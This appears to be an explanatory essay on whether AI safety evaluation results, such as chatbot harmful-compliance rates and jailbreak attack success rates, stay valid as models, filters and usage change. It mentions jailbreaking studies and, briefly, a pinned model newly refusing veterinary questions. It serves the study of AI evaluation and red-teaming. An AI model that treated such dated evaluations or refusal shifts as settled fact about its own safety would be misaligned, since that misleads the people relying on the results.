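# Do AI Safety Measurements Stay True? Instrument Validity and Representativeness over Time

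## What is the difference between an accurate measurement and one that still represents the system later?

AI safety measurements estimate how an AI system behaves where harm is possible. For example, they might test how often a chatbot complies with a request for a phishing page, or whether a hiring tool scores men and women differently. Developers, regulators and customers use the results to decide whether to release, approve or buy a system, usually some time after the test, and they often keep relying on them for months. A result can mislead them in two ways. The test lacks *instrument validity* if it measured the wrong thing or measured it badly. Even a valid result lacks *representativeness over time* if the system has changed since the test.

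Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests on 1 March, and it complies with 20 of them, a rate of 2.0% with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. The evaluator chose the requests well and graded every answer correctly, and the true rate on that day is 2%. On 1 May the provider changes the chatbot, and the true rate rises to 5%. In June a company that is considering the chatbot for its customers looks up the March figure. The figure was accurate in March, but it is now less than half the true rate. The interval was also correct, but it covers only uncertainty about the rate on 1 March and doesn't account for later changes.

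The company needed to know the *quantity of interest*, which is the property its decision depends on, as it stands when the decision is made. In this case, that was the compliance rate in June. The March test was a *point-in-time measurement* of the compliance rate in March.

### From a concept to a number

The 2.0% is a measurement, which is a value for some property of a system, obtained by a fixed procedure. People agree on what length and temperature are, and argue at most about how to measure them. "Safety" and "harmfulness" are harder to measure because nobody can observe them directly and people disagree about what they include. Social scientists call such a property a *construct*.

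In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted a four-level framework from the social sciences for getting from a construct to a number. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a term. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to things an observer can check. They then build a measurement instrument from the definition and apply it to get measurements. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, researchers pick particular groups and linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. The instrument is a set of annotators with written guidelines and a rule for adding up the patterns they find, and the measurement is the total.

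The chatbot test has the same four levels. "Harmful compliance" is the background concept. A systematised version might be any answer that gives usable steps towards an act the provider's policy forbids. The instrument consists of the 1,000 requests, the grader and the counting rule, and the measurement is 2.0%. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to tell what they measured.

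None of the four levels includes a date unless someone adds one. Wallach and colleagues point out that the framework traditionally leaves out the population and the sampling design, and that researchers must recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. Physical metrology is stricter. In *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) requires anyone who specifies a quantity to describe the state of the thing that has that quantity. For an AI service, that state is the *system configuration*, which consists of the model version and its prompts, tools, memory, permissions, filters and settings. By that standard, "the chatbot's compliance rate" is an incomplete specification, and adding the configuration and date, as in "the compliance rate of this configuration on 1 March", brings it much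 closer to complete.

Instrument validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, on the system and date tested. According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), when validity is low, errors are systematic and move the observed score away from the true one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists some of the evidence researchers can collect. They can check whether the test items cover the whole construct or only the part that is easy to test (content validity), and whether scores correlate with something external, such as behaviour in deployment (criterion validity).

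A test is *reliable* if it gives much the same score when repeated under the same conditions, even if that score is wrong every time. One source of unreliability is *sampling error*, the gap that arises because the evaluator happened to draw certain requests and answers rather than others. Its size depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for generalised accuracy is wider, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across the universe. Even the wider interval does not cover performance at later dates.

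Many published tests are weak on these basics, even before considering change over time. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions, which benchmark authors sometimes present as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. The paper recommends calling them an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead, a small but useful change because these terms make it clear that the result describes the occasion on which it was measured.

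### The error in an old result

The distance between the March score and the June rate splits into three parts. Write *q*(*t*) for the true rate at time *t*, with *t*₀ for the test date and *t*₁ for the date of the decision. Let *x* be the score the evaluator obtained at *t*₀, and *m* the average score that the same instrument would have given at *t*₀ over endless fresh samples. Then

*x* − *q*(*t*₁) = [*x* − *m*] + [*m* − *q*(*t*₀)] + [*q*(*t*₀) − *q*(*t*₁)]

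or, in words, total error = sampling error + instrument bias + change in the quantity (counted as negative when the rate has risen). Because *m* and *q*(*t*₀) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, the equation holds whatever the values are. In the example the parts are 0, 0 and −3 percentage points.

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. If the company had sampled 100,000 requests in March instead of 1,000, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 1.9% to 2.1%, but the estimate would have been just as far from the June rate.

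Instrument bias behaves differently, as a formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, makes clear. They study attack success rates, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a grader judges successful. The grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. For a true rate α, the expected score is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

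where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Take a grader (invented again) that catches 90% of real compliances and flags 1% of harmless answers. With a true rate of 2% the expected score is 1.8% + 0.98%, or about 2.8%. More than a third of the "compliances" are false alarms, even though the grader is right about 99% of the time. The number of requests does not appear in the formula, so more testing can't remove the bias.

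The table gives the three parts, in percentage points, for four versions of the March test.

| Test on 1 March | Sampling error (95% range) | Instrument bias | Change by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, perfect grader | about ±0.9 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 100,000 requests, perfect grader | about ±0.1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1,000 requests, flawed grader | about ±1.0 | +0.8 | −3.0 |
| 100,000 requests, flawed grader | about ±0.1 | +0.8 | −3.0 |

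No change to the March test would have altered the last column. Whether anything known in March could have bounded it, and how to quantify it, are separate problems.

The parts can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel. A worse grader that wrongly flagged about 3.3% of harmless answers would have reported 5% in March, which happens to be exactly the correct figure for June. Agreement with a later value is therefore poor evidence that the instrument was sound.

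Instrument bias can also look like a change in the system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two rival systems with the same true attack success rate, 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader's errors are distributed differently across the two sets of answers, the expected scores are 46% and 60%. The same arithmetic applies to two versions of one service, so an evaluator who repeated the test after an update could report a 14-point rise when the true rate had not changed.

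*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) used five instruments to measure eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes. Of the preference signal specific to a model, 87.6% depended on the choice of instrument. Preferences may well be an extreme case, since it is not obvious that a model has stable ones to measure. Still, anyone who switched from one of those instruments to another between March and June would have had little hope of distinguishing a real change in the model from the effect of the switch.

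The change term can be nonzero without a new model. Suppose the quantity of interest is harmful answers per query in actual use. Yu and colleagues estimate such a figure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in real traffic. For self-harm requests to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, they combine a refusal rate of 97.8% with a prevalence of 5 in 10,000 queries, giving roughly one harmful answer in 90,000 queries. If the prevalence doubled, the quantity of interest would also double, even if the model and its refusal rate stayed the same.

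Researchers have given this term much less attention than the other two. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating AI agents (systems that take actions through tools), classified only 14 of them (5.3%) as mainly about whether evidence persists over time. A second reviewer labelled the same papers and counted 10. A single reviewer selected the papers, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the topic comes last or tied for last in almost every count in the survey. The exception is a count that splits safety into two topics and covers only papers from before 2025, in which adversarial security is rarer.

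### Is an outdated result an invalid one?

Some writers would object to the split between validity and representativeness. They apply validity to the conclusion drawn from a score, so to them a conclusion about June drawn from a March score is simply an invalid conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) takes this approach and cites the validity theorist Michael Kane, who holds that almost every interpretation of a test score depends on generalising beyond the observations made. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) similarly counts generalisation across populations, settings and tasks as an aspect of construct validity.

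This is a reasonable use of the word, and it makes the March figure invalid for the company's purpose even though the test has no flaw. But if one word covers both failures, an evaluator can't tell from "the result is not valid" whether to repair the grader or run the same test again. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalising from a test score to expected performance: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one identical distribution, and there are enough of them. For data that arrive over time, they allow a weaker version of the second condition, such as stationarity, meaning that the statistical properties of the process stay constant. A change to the chatbot on 1 May violates stationarity but not the other two conditions.

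Empirical researchers outside AI safety draw a similar distinction. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) includes a checklist for studies that use AI-generated measurements. If the validation data differ from the main data, for instance because they come from another period, researchers following the checklist state whether they rely on "outcome stability" or "measurement stability" and give their evidence for it.

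### Four combinations

A result can be valid or invalid when it is measured and representative or unrepresentative of the system later, and all four combinations occur.

A valid result that remains representative is what everyone hopes for, and Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reports something close to one. He had language models from five providers decide whether and how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and ran the audit three times over 13 months. Since the pitch stayed fixed within each study, a difference in funding has few explanations other than the founder's profile. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. Anyone who had concluded from the 2025 audit that these models favour elite degrees would still have been right a year later. (This is a single-author preprint, and the finding concerns one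 simulated task.)

The same audit also contains valid results that stopped being representative. In the one model that its provider still served under its 2025 name, the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, and its size differed again in successor models. A fund that had used the 2025 figure to correct its model's decisions would now be over-correcting. Facchini concludes that an audit can be methodologically sound and yet no longer accurate, and he treats *temporal validity*, the extent to which a finding holds at a later time, as a property of the result and not of the model. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from classroom trials that an estimate can keep high internal validity for the version studied while becoming less and less informative about the version in use.

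Chouldechova and colleagues describe a likely case of an invalid result that would stay the same if the test were repeated. Another team had published 160 supposedly harmful prompts and reported that attacks in the category "Political Activities" succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such use. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model has little reason to refuse most of these, so a repeat of the test would probably produce another high score. An evaluator who checked only whether the score had changed might take the agreement as evidence that the first result was valid.

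Results that are both invalid and unrepresentative are the easiest to overlook, because each failure can hide the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking study in which two automated graders often misclassified the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, as harmful. The researchers who ran that study noted that such false alarms were rare with other models. An uncorrected score would have overstated the danger of Claude 2.1 at the time, and Anthropic has since replaced the model many times. If someone now ran the same graders on a newer Claude model and found a lower rate of harmful output, part of the apparent improvement could come from fewer false alarms.

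Whether a result still represents the system also depends on the claim it is used to support. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports on Google's Gemini before and after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. The model classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly both times, but after the update it got three tasks wrong that it had previously got right, and three right that it had previously got wrong. The earlier result still represented overall accuracy, but no longer represented performance on half of the tasks. Twelve tasks are far too few for reliable estimates, but they show that average accuracy can stay the same while results on many individual tasks change.

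### Which system, and when?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes that the central question about a deployed system is what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions, rather than what score the system achieved. A measurement might support any of three claims about time, and reports on AI systems often conflate them.

The narrowest target of a measurement is the tested version on the test date. In the invented example, this is the chatbot as configured on 1 March. The 2.0% estimate with its interval is a complete answer for that version, and only sampling error and instrument bias can make it wrong.

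A customer or regulator usually cares about the service over a period. Suppose that from 1 March to 30 June, with equal traffic every day, the true rate of harmful answers is 2% for the first 61 days and 5% for the last 61. The average is then 3.5% and the peak is 5%. Predicting the number of harmful answers requires the average, while checking a promise never to exceed 4% requires the peak. One test on 1 March gives neither figure unless the rate stays constant.

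Regulation can allow an old measurement to stand in for a current one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and Facchini points out that the result then serves as evidence for up to a year. The auditor measures what one model name returns on one date, but the employer relies on the result to describe the service throughout that period.

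Fixing the model version makes a measurement more likely to represent the system later, but doesn't guarantee it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August answers from one pinned checkpoint, a saved model version that customers request by a fixed name. One component of the measured bias had halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The paper's explanation is that customers have no setting that controls the provider's serving layer, the software that runs the model and passes on its answers.

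Future versions are a different kind of target because they may not exist on the test date. A sentence such as "Claude is unlikely to comply", with no version attached, can lead readers to apply a result to every later model of that name. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) illustrates how much successors can differ, though its task was not a safety test. Two versions of Anthropic's Opus model reviewed the same 24 research papers, with an instruction that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 gave 92% of them an accepting score and Opus 5.5 gave 12%. The version mattered more than the prompt or client software: across several changes to these, the accept share of any one model moved by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

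## Can a measurement made now justify a claim about a later time?

A measurement made now can justify a claim about a later time only together with an assumption, such as that the system has not changed since the test. The assumption is needed because the measurement includes no observations of the later time. Social scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about how far such assumptions can be relied on, and most of their arguments also apply to AI tests.

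### Cronbach's claim that generalisations decay

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach urged his colleagues to look for "a network of laws which permits prediction". According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he and a collaborator then spent ten years looking for rules about which students learn best from which kind of teaching. A typical rule would have assigned students with strong verbal and weak spatial ability to one method and students with the opposite profile to another. Almost none of the rules held up in more than one study.

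In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1975) concluded that "generalizations decay". Some of the effects he had looked for changed quickly and others depended heavily on context, so researchers "cannot store up generalizations and constructs for ultimate assembly into a network". He still thought that each generation of social scientists should "pin down the contemporary facts".

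The search may have failed for reasons other than decay over time, since studies that disagree may also differ in their schools and students. But in an earlier essay on evaluating school courses, which the National Academy of Sciences memoir quotes, he also objected that an experiment can only "compare the present version of one course with the present version of another". If the developers of the losing course improved it, the result might well reverse. Comparisons between AI models have the same limitation.

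Cronbach's best-known statistic, coefficient alpha, estimates a test's reliability from a single sitting, so it doesn't show how scores would vary between sittings at different times. His later generalizability theory treats the occasion as a source of error, alongside test items and raters, but researchers can estimate that error only if they test on several occasions.

*Is generalization decay a fundamental law of psychology? (2024)*, a short commentary, goes further and treats decay as law-like, on the grounds that human behaviour is metastable (it holds steady for a while and then shifts) and that all the data come from a very short period of human history. Both reasons are about people. Whether results about AI systems decay, and how fast, therefore depends on how those systems behave, and we can't determine it in advance from Cronbach's claim.

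### Munger's argument

The political scientist Kevin Munger makes a more general argument, which would apply to any object of study that changes. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, treats temporal validity as a form of external validity, the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. The other setting in this case is the future. He restated the argument in 2023 with three premises:

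1. External validity requires knowledge of the target setting.
2. The target setting for a prediction is in the future.
3. Nobody can have knowledge of the future.

If all three are true, nobody can show that a finding will hold later.

The first premise comes from the way statisticians carry a result from one place to another. Suppose a trial shows that a job-training programme raised earnings in town A, and officials want to predict its effect in town B. They can estimate the effect for each type of person in A and then weight the estimates by the make-up of B:

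effect in B = sum over types of (effect on that type in A) × (share of that type in B)

This works under strong assumptions. The programme has to be the same in both towns, and the town must make no difference once the officials know a person's type. Every type of person in B must also appear in A, which statisticians call the support condition. The officials also need to know who lives in B.

The second premise is true by definition for anyone who wants to act on a finding. Munger defends the third by pointing out that the future can contain types that did not exist when researchers collected the data. His example is government censorship, which used to secure favourable media coverage for a regime but stopped working during the Arab Spring, once enough people had camera phones and internet access. In every study from before the mid-2000s, the variable "has a smartphone" was zero or undefined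 for everyone, so the support condition failed. No reweighting of the old data could have revealed what smartphones would do.

More data of the same kind don't fix this. Munger cites ten replications, with 508,000 households in total, in which the error from extrapolating to a new site was about ten times the standard error of the estimated effect, though those sites differed in place rather than time. He also reports a more successful case, in which researchers used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study how the sex of a family's first two children affects whether the parents have more. Once their models included more than 50 country-years, they could generally extrapolate to others without bias. But if a country strictly enforced a two-child limit, the effect there would drop to zero, and nothing in the older data would show it.

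We can carry a finding forward only if we assume that the later setting is similar enough to the earlier one, and that judgement has to come from theory. Findings lose more of their value over time when the object of study changes fast. Munger formally defines the rate of change as the shortest time in which something new appears. That time should shrink as change speeds up, but he has it grow. The definition is muddled, but his examples make the idea clear enough. In 2020 Meta and a group of independent academics ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that gave some users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021, and the study appeared in 2023. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls it "already historical" and points out that nobody can replicate it, because the platforms of 2020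 no longer exist.

One of his remedies is to collect more descriptive data with an instrument that stays the same for years, as the long-running American National Election Studies do. Such data show change over time, but only while the instrument keeps working. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes three surveys of Princeton students' ethnic stereotypes. By 1969 fewer than 5% of students chose certain words from the 1933 list, while a term the researchers had added in 1951 had become more popular. If the researchers had kept the original list, they would have missed the newer stereotype.

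### The reply from "Gnostic notes"

Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, answer that Munger holds predictions to a standard that no study meets. In his argument the researcher is "agnostic", meaning unwilling to make strong assumptions about how the world works, and randomised trials are the model of agnostic research. But even a perfect trial assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome and that the treatment has no hidden variants. Jang and colleagues would have researchers be sceptical of assumptions and look for ones they can accept. People predict that flicking a switch will turn off the light because they understand the mechanism and expect it to stay the same in ordinary conditions. (Munger told them privately that the "fully agnostic" wording was meant to reflect the usual case for randomised trials and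 not his own view.)

They also argue that change is sometimes predictable. The economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasting models fail in the long run largely because people learn and adapt. Researchers can study the incentives that people adapt to. Goodhart's law describes one such process, in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For example, after US authorities published death rates for surgery, outcomes for sicker patients are thought to have worsened, partly because hospitals could improve their published rates by treating healthier patients. Jang and colleagues give AI benchmarks as another example, since companies have a strong incentive to adapt their models to well-known tests.

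Finally, they argue that a finding can be useful after it stops being accurate. The germ theory of disease amounts to advice to look for a microorganism first. That advice is often wrong, because many diseases have other causes, but it still gives doctors a place to start.

### What each side establishes

Munger's three premises prove less than they seem to, because "knowledge" has to mean the same thing in the first and the third. If it means observation, the third premise is true but the first is false, because people correctly predict what a light switch will do tomorrow without having observed it. If it means well-supported belief, the first is true but the third is false, because people have well-supported beliefs about many future facts, such as tomorrow's sunrise. The 2019 paper's narrower claim, that no amount of past data determines a later value and that theory has to fill the gap,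 still holds.

Jang and colleagues don't really dispute this. They define the "gnosis" of their title as beliefs about the underlying process that are at least partly unverifiable. Most of their examples explain a change after it happened. A researcher who knows that hospitals respond to published death rates can tell which way the rates may mislead, but not when or by how much. They give no case in which someone used a mechanism to predict the size of a later effect and then checked the prediction. They show that projection can be reasonable, but anyone who projects a particular number still has to defend the mechanism behind it.

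Munger and Jang and colleagues disagree mainly about how to spend research money. Munger thinks rigorous causal studies cost too much where findings decay quickly, while Jang and colleagues think researchers can still learn from such findings how a system works. Both can be right about AI safety. An evaluator may be able to use an outdated compliance rate to choose which attacks to try next, but it is a poor basis for approving a product.

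A developer can store an AI model and run it again in three years, which nobody can do with a population of voters. An AI evaluator can therefore sometimes ensure that nothing has changed, while a social scientist can only assume it. But a provider can replace a model for all its customers in a day, and few human populations change that fast.

### When benchmark results can form a chain

Most decisions about AI depend on several inferences in a row, any of which can fail as time passes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases *projectible* if the evidence warrants it for a stated target and use. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that the same observations always fit rival predictions. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are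 green if first examined before some future date and blue if first examined afterwards. The observations alone therefore don't settle whether emeralds first examined after that date will be green or blue.

The invented chatbot from the previous section poses the same problem as the grue emerald. Its March test fits "2% throughout the year" and "2% until 1 May, then 5%" equally well, and the second was true. Knowing that the provider planned to update it in May would have helped to choose between them.

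Reynolds's main point is that two warranted inferences don't automatically make a warranted chain. In his notation, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two inferences and Warr means "has enough support for the declared use",

Warr(*C*₁) and Warr(*C*₂) does not imply Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

To check a chain of inferences, an evaluator compares the two sides of each link on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differ, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the inference holds despite the difference. A result for one model build and period does not apply to a later one just because the product kept its name.

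Suppose the company in the chatbot example studies its own traffic in May and finds that one query in 1,000 is harmful. It multiplies this by the March compliance rate of 2% and expects one harmful answer in 50,000 queries. Both inputs were accurate when measured, but the chatbot that received the May traffic complied with 5% of harmful queries, so the true figure is one in 20,000. The calculation fails because it combines measurements of different chatbot configurations from different periods. The company could have seen this by comparing their dates and configurations.

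A chain can also fail when all five descriptions match. Reynolds imagines several AI systems that draft legal memos, and lawyers who catch 90% of the defects across all the drafts. If the better systems mostly make mistakes that lawyers find hard to spot, the 90% figure overstates how much review helps with those systems. Similarly, a review team's catch rate from March might not apply to a later model whose errors are rarer but more convincing, even if the team and its instructions stayed the same.

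Reynolds's longest example, with invented results, is a law firm that tests a frozen research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses. One defective memo gets past the lawyers. The upper 95% bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the firm's limit of 3%, so the evidence supports using the assistant for such requests. The study gives no estimate for a later model or database, and Reynolds marks the inference to those versions "unresolved". That label seems right, because the study also provides no evidence that the new version is worse. The firm could test on a later period, or make its approval conditional on a retest after any update. The retest condition protects future decisions, but it provides no information about a change that has already happened.

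After an update, evaluators need to re-examine only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it changed, so the firm could keep its request definitions and scoring rules. The framework hasn't been tested in practice, and Reynolds says researchers still need to compare decisions made with and without it. It also has Munger's smartphone problem, because it depends on evaluators thinking of the right differences to look for.

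### Assumptions that carry a safety result forward

Three assumptions can do the work that Munger leaves to theory: the system is unchanged, its use is unchanged, or something has changed through a mechanism that the evaluator understands. The formula for the two towns shows what the first two contribute. For an AI service it becomes

overall compliance rate = sum over request types of (compliance rate for that type) × (share of that type among harmful requests)

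An unchanged system keeps the first factor fixed, and unchanged use keeps the second. Munger draws up a similar grid for social science, with stable or unstable effects and a constant or changing population. For AI tests it looks like this:

| | Same mix of requests | Different mix of requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Same system** | The old rate still applies | Reweight the old rates, and test any new request type |
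| **Changed system** | Test again, or rely on a known mechanism | Do the same, with the new mix |

If a system's whole configuration stays the same, the compliance rate measured now for each type of request will still hold later, even if users start sending a different mix of requests. Pinning the model version doesn't guarantee that the rest of the configuration stays the same.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 March requests concerned fraud and half concerned weapons, and that the chatbot complied with 16 of the fraud requests (3.2%) and 4 of the weapons requests (0.8%). If fraud later makes up 80% of harmful requests, the expected overall rate can be calculated without a new test as 0.8 × 3.2% + 0.2 × 0.8%, or about 2.7%. Suppose instead that a tenth of harmful requests come as images, which the March test did not include, while the rest keep the old mix. The March data are then consistent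 with any overall rate from 1.8%, if the chatbot refuses all of the images, to 11.8%, if it complies with all of them.

Assuming that the mix of requests will stay the same does little to justify a claim about a later time unless the system also stays the same, because a changed system may answer the same requests differently. The assumption can also easily fail for safety measurements, because people who want harmful output look for wordings that work and share them. The system's own refusals can therefore change the mix of requests, which is the kind of adaptation Lucas described.

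A measurement made now can justify a claim about a later time if the evaluator knows what changed in between and can work out the effect. Suppose the provider's only change is a filter that reads each finished answer and either passes it unchanged or replaces it with a refusal. Every answer that complies with a harmful request after the change would also have complied before it. If the compliance rate was 2% before the change, it is therefore at most 2% afterward on the same requests. The argument fails if users rephrase blocked requests and try again, because the requests are then different. Few updates are this simple. When a provider retrains the model, nobody can yet derive the new compliance rate from a description of the training.

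A pattern that has persisted across many models, such as the preference for founders with elite degrees, supports a claim about later models less strongly than a known mechanism does, because nobody knows what would end the pattern. For example, Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer in which a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Statistical bounds based on past rates of change have a similar weakness, since they depend on future changes resembling past ones.

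Usually, no single party can check all of these assumptions. The developer knows whether the model or its filters changed, and the customer knows what its users ask. Reynolds concludes that customers need notice of updates, and that a customer who can neither freeze a version nor find out what changed should approve the model for a narrower use or not approve it at all.

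## What changes in an AI system after it has been measured?

A test result can stop describing an AI system because someone retrained the model or changed the software around it. Even if the system stays the same, the result can become outdated when people use the system differently or find a better way to draw out its abilities. The table lists six sources of change.

| What changes | Who controls it | What an outside evaluator can see | Results most at risk |
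|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer | A new name or an announcement, if there is one | All results about behaviour |
| How the provider serves a model, or which model a name returns | The provider or a hosting company | Replacements in changelogs; serving changes seldom | Rates, and comparisons between dates |
| Prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources and filters | The provider, and customers who build on the model | Customers see their own changes and few of the provider's | Refusal rates, and results about actions |
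| Methods of drawing out a fixed model's abilities | Anyone with access to the model | Published methods only | Claims that the model cannot do something |
| Users, tasks and scale of use | Users, and companies that offer the product | Little, because the provider holds the logs | Rates and totals in actual use |
| Memory, or learning during use | The provider and the user together | At most the memory of the evaluator's own account | Results from short tests on new accounts |

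### New weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and further training changes them. Retraining that targets one behaviour can shift others, so any earlier behavioural result may no longer hold. The developer of a closed model decides when to retrain it, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain their own copy.

Outsiders usually learn that a model has new weights when its name changes, but two sets of weights can share a name. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's first report on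 "Mythos Preview" described the older checkpoint, so a reader who relied only on the name could easily have underestimated the newer one.

### Version drift and product drift

Customers call a provider's model over the internet by an identifier such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini distinguishes two ways in which the system behind an identifier can change. In *version drift*, the identifier still denotes the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for example its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces the model, redirects requests to another one or retires it. (The term isn't settled: *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* uses "version drift" for differences between successive releases.)

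Anthropic caused version drift on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights but a new safety filter. Google caused product drift that October by sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so a customer could have been using a different model without noticing.

Facchini reviewed the public documents of six firms and found that providers usually give dates for product drift on their websites, though not in the model's responses, and rarely give dates for version drift. OpenAI, for instance, states that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model. None of the firms' contracts guaranteed that a specific model would stay the same or that customers would be told about changes.

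The outputs don't show which kind of drift occurred. If a score changes, the provider may have changed a filter or silently substituted another model, so Facchini claims only that what the identifier returned has changed. That shows that an old rate is out of date, but not which other results to discard, because a new filter doesn't change the model's underlying abilities, while a new model may have different ones.

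Customers can reduce the risk by requesting a pinned version, but they have to read the naming rules closely. According to Anthropic's platform documentation, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. The company says it does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Facchini notes that this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Those exclusions may matter especially for safety tests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that, between June and August 2026, a pinned Claude model began refusing two veterinary questions. A new filter would explain the refusals without any change to the weights, but outsiders can't confirm that explanation.

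### Prompts, tools and filters

A model's weights are one part of a product. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses the term "system distance" for changes in the other parts, such as search, tools, memory, routing and reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers). In one example, Anthropic could route requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards to another model, Opus 4.8. Harmful requests are the most likely to trigger safeguards, so a test of Fable 5's refusals could partly measure Opus 4.8.

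In spring 2026 Anthropic made three changes of this kind to Claude Code, its programming tool, and users complained that the tool had become worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes how the company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays, and reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug in how the tool cached earlier work. Anthropic says that on 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives before the user's request) to make answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

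Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic has not confirmed everything she reported, but her logs came from the product people were using.

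These failures did not affect the programming interface (API) through which customers call the models directly, so an evaluator testing there would have found nothing wrong. They were failures of quality, not safety, but a safety test through the API could miss a harmful change to a product's prompt in the same way. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found signs that the choice between API and consumer interface, and whether search was on, can influence results on two safety and bias benchmarks. The study covered only one model family in one period.

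### Better ways to use a fixed model

*Elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, can improve long after the model's release without any action by the provider.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early techniques, which they called post-training enhancements. These include better prompts, access to tools, and "scaffolding", meaning software that organises a model's work into steps. Some also require a little further training. To compare techniques, the paper asks how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute *C*′, then

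compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

For example, one team taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it then outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people besides the developer can afford it. Davidson and colleagues relied on other teams' published results and have limited confidence in any single estimate.

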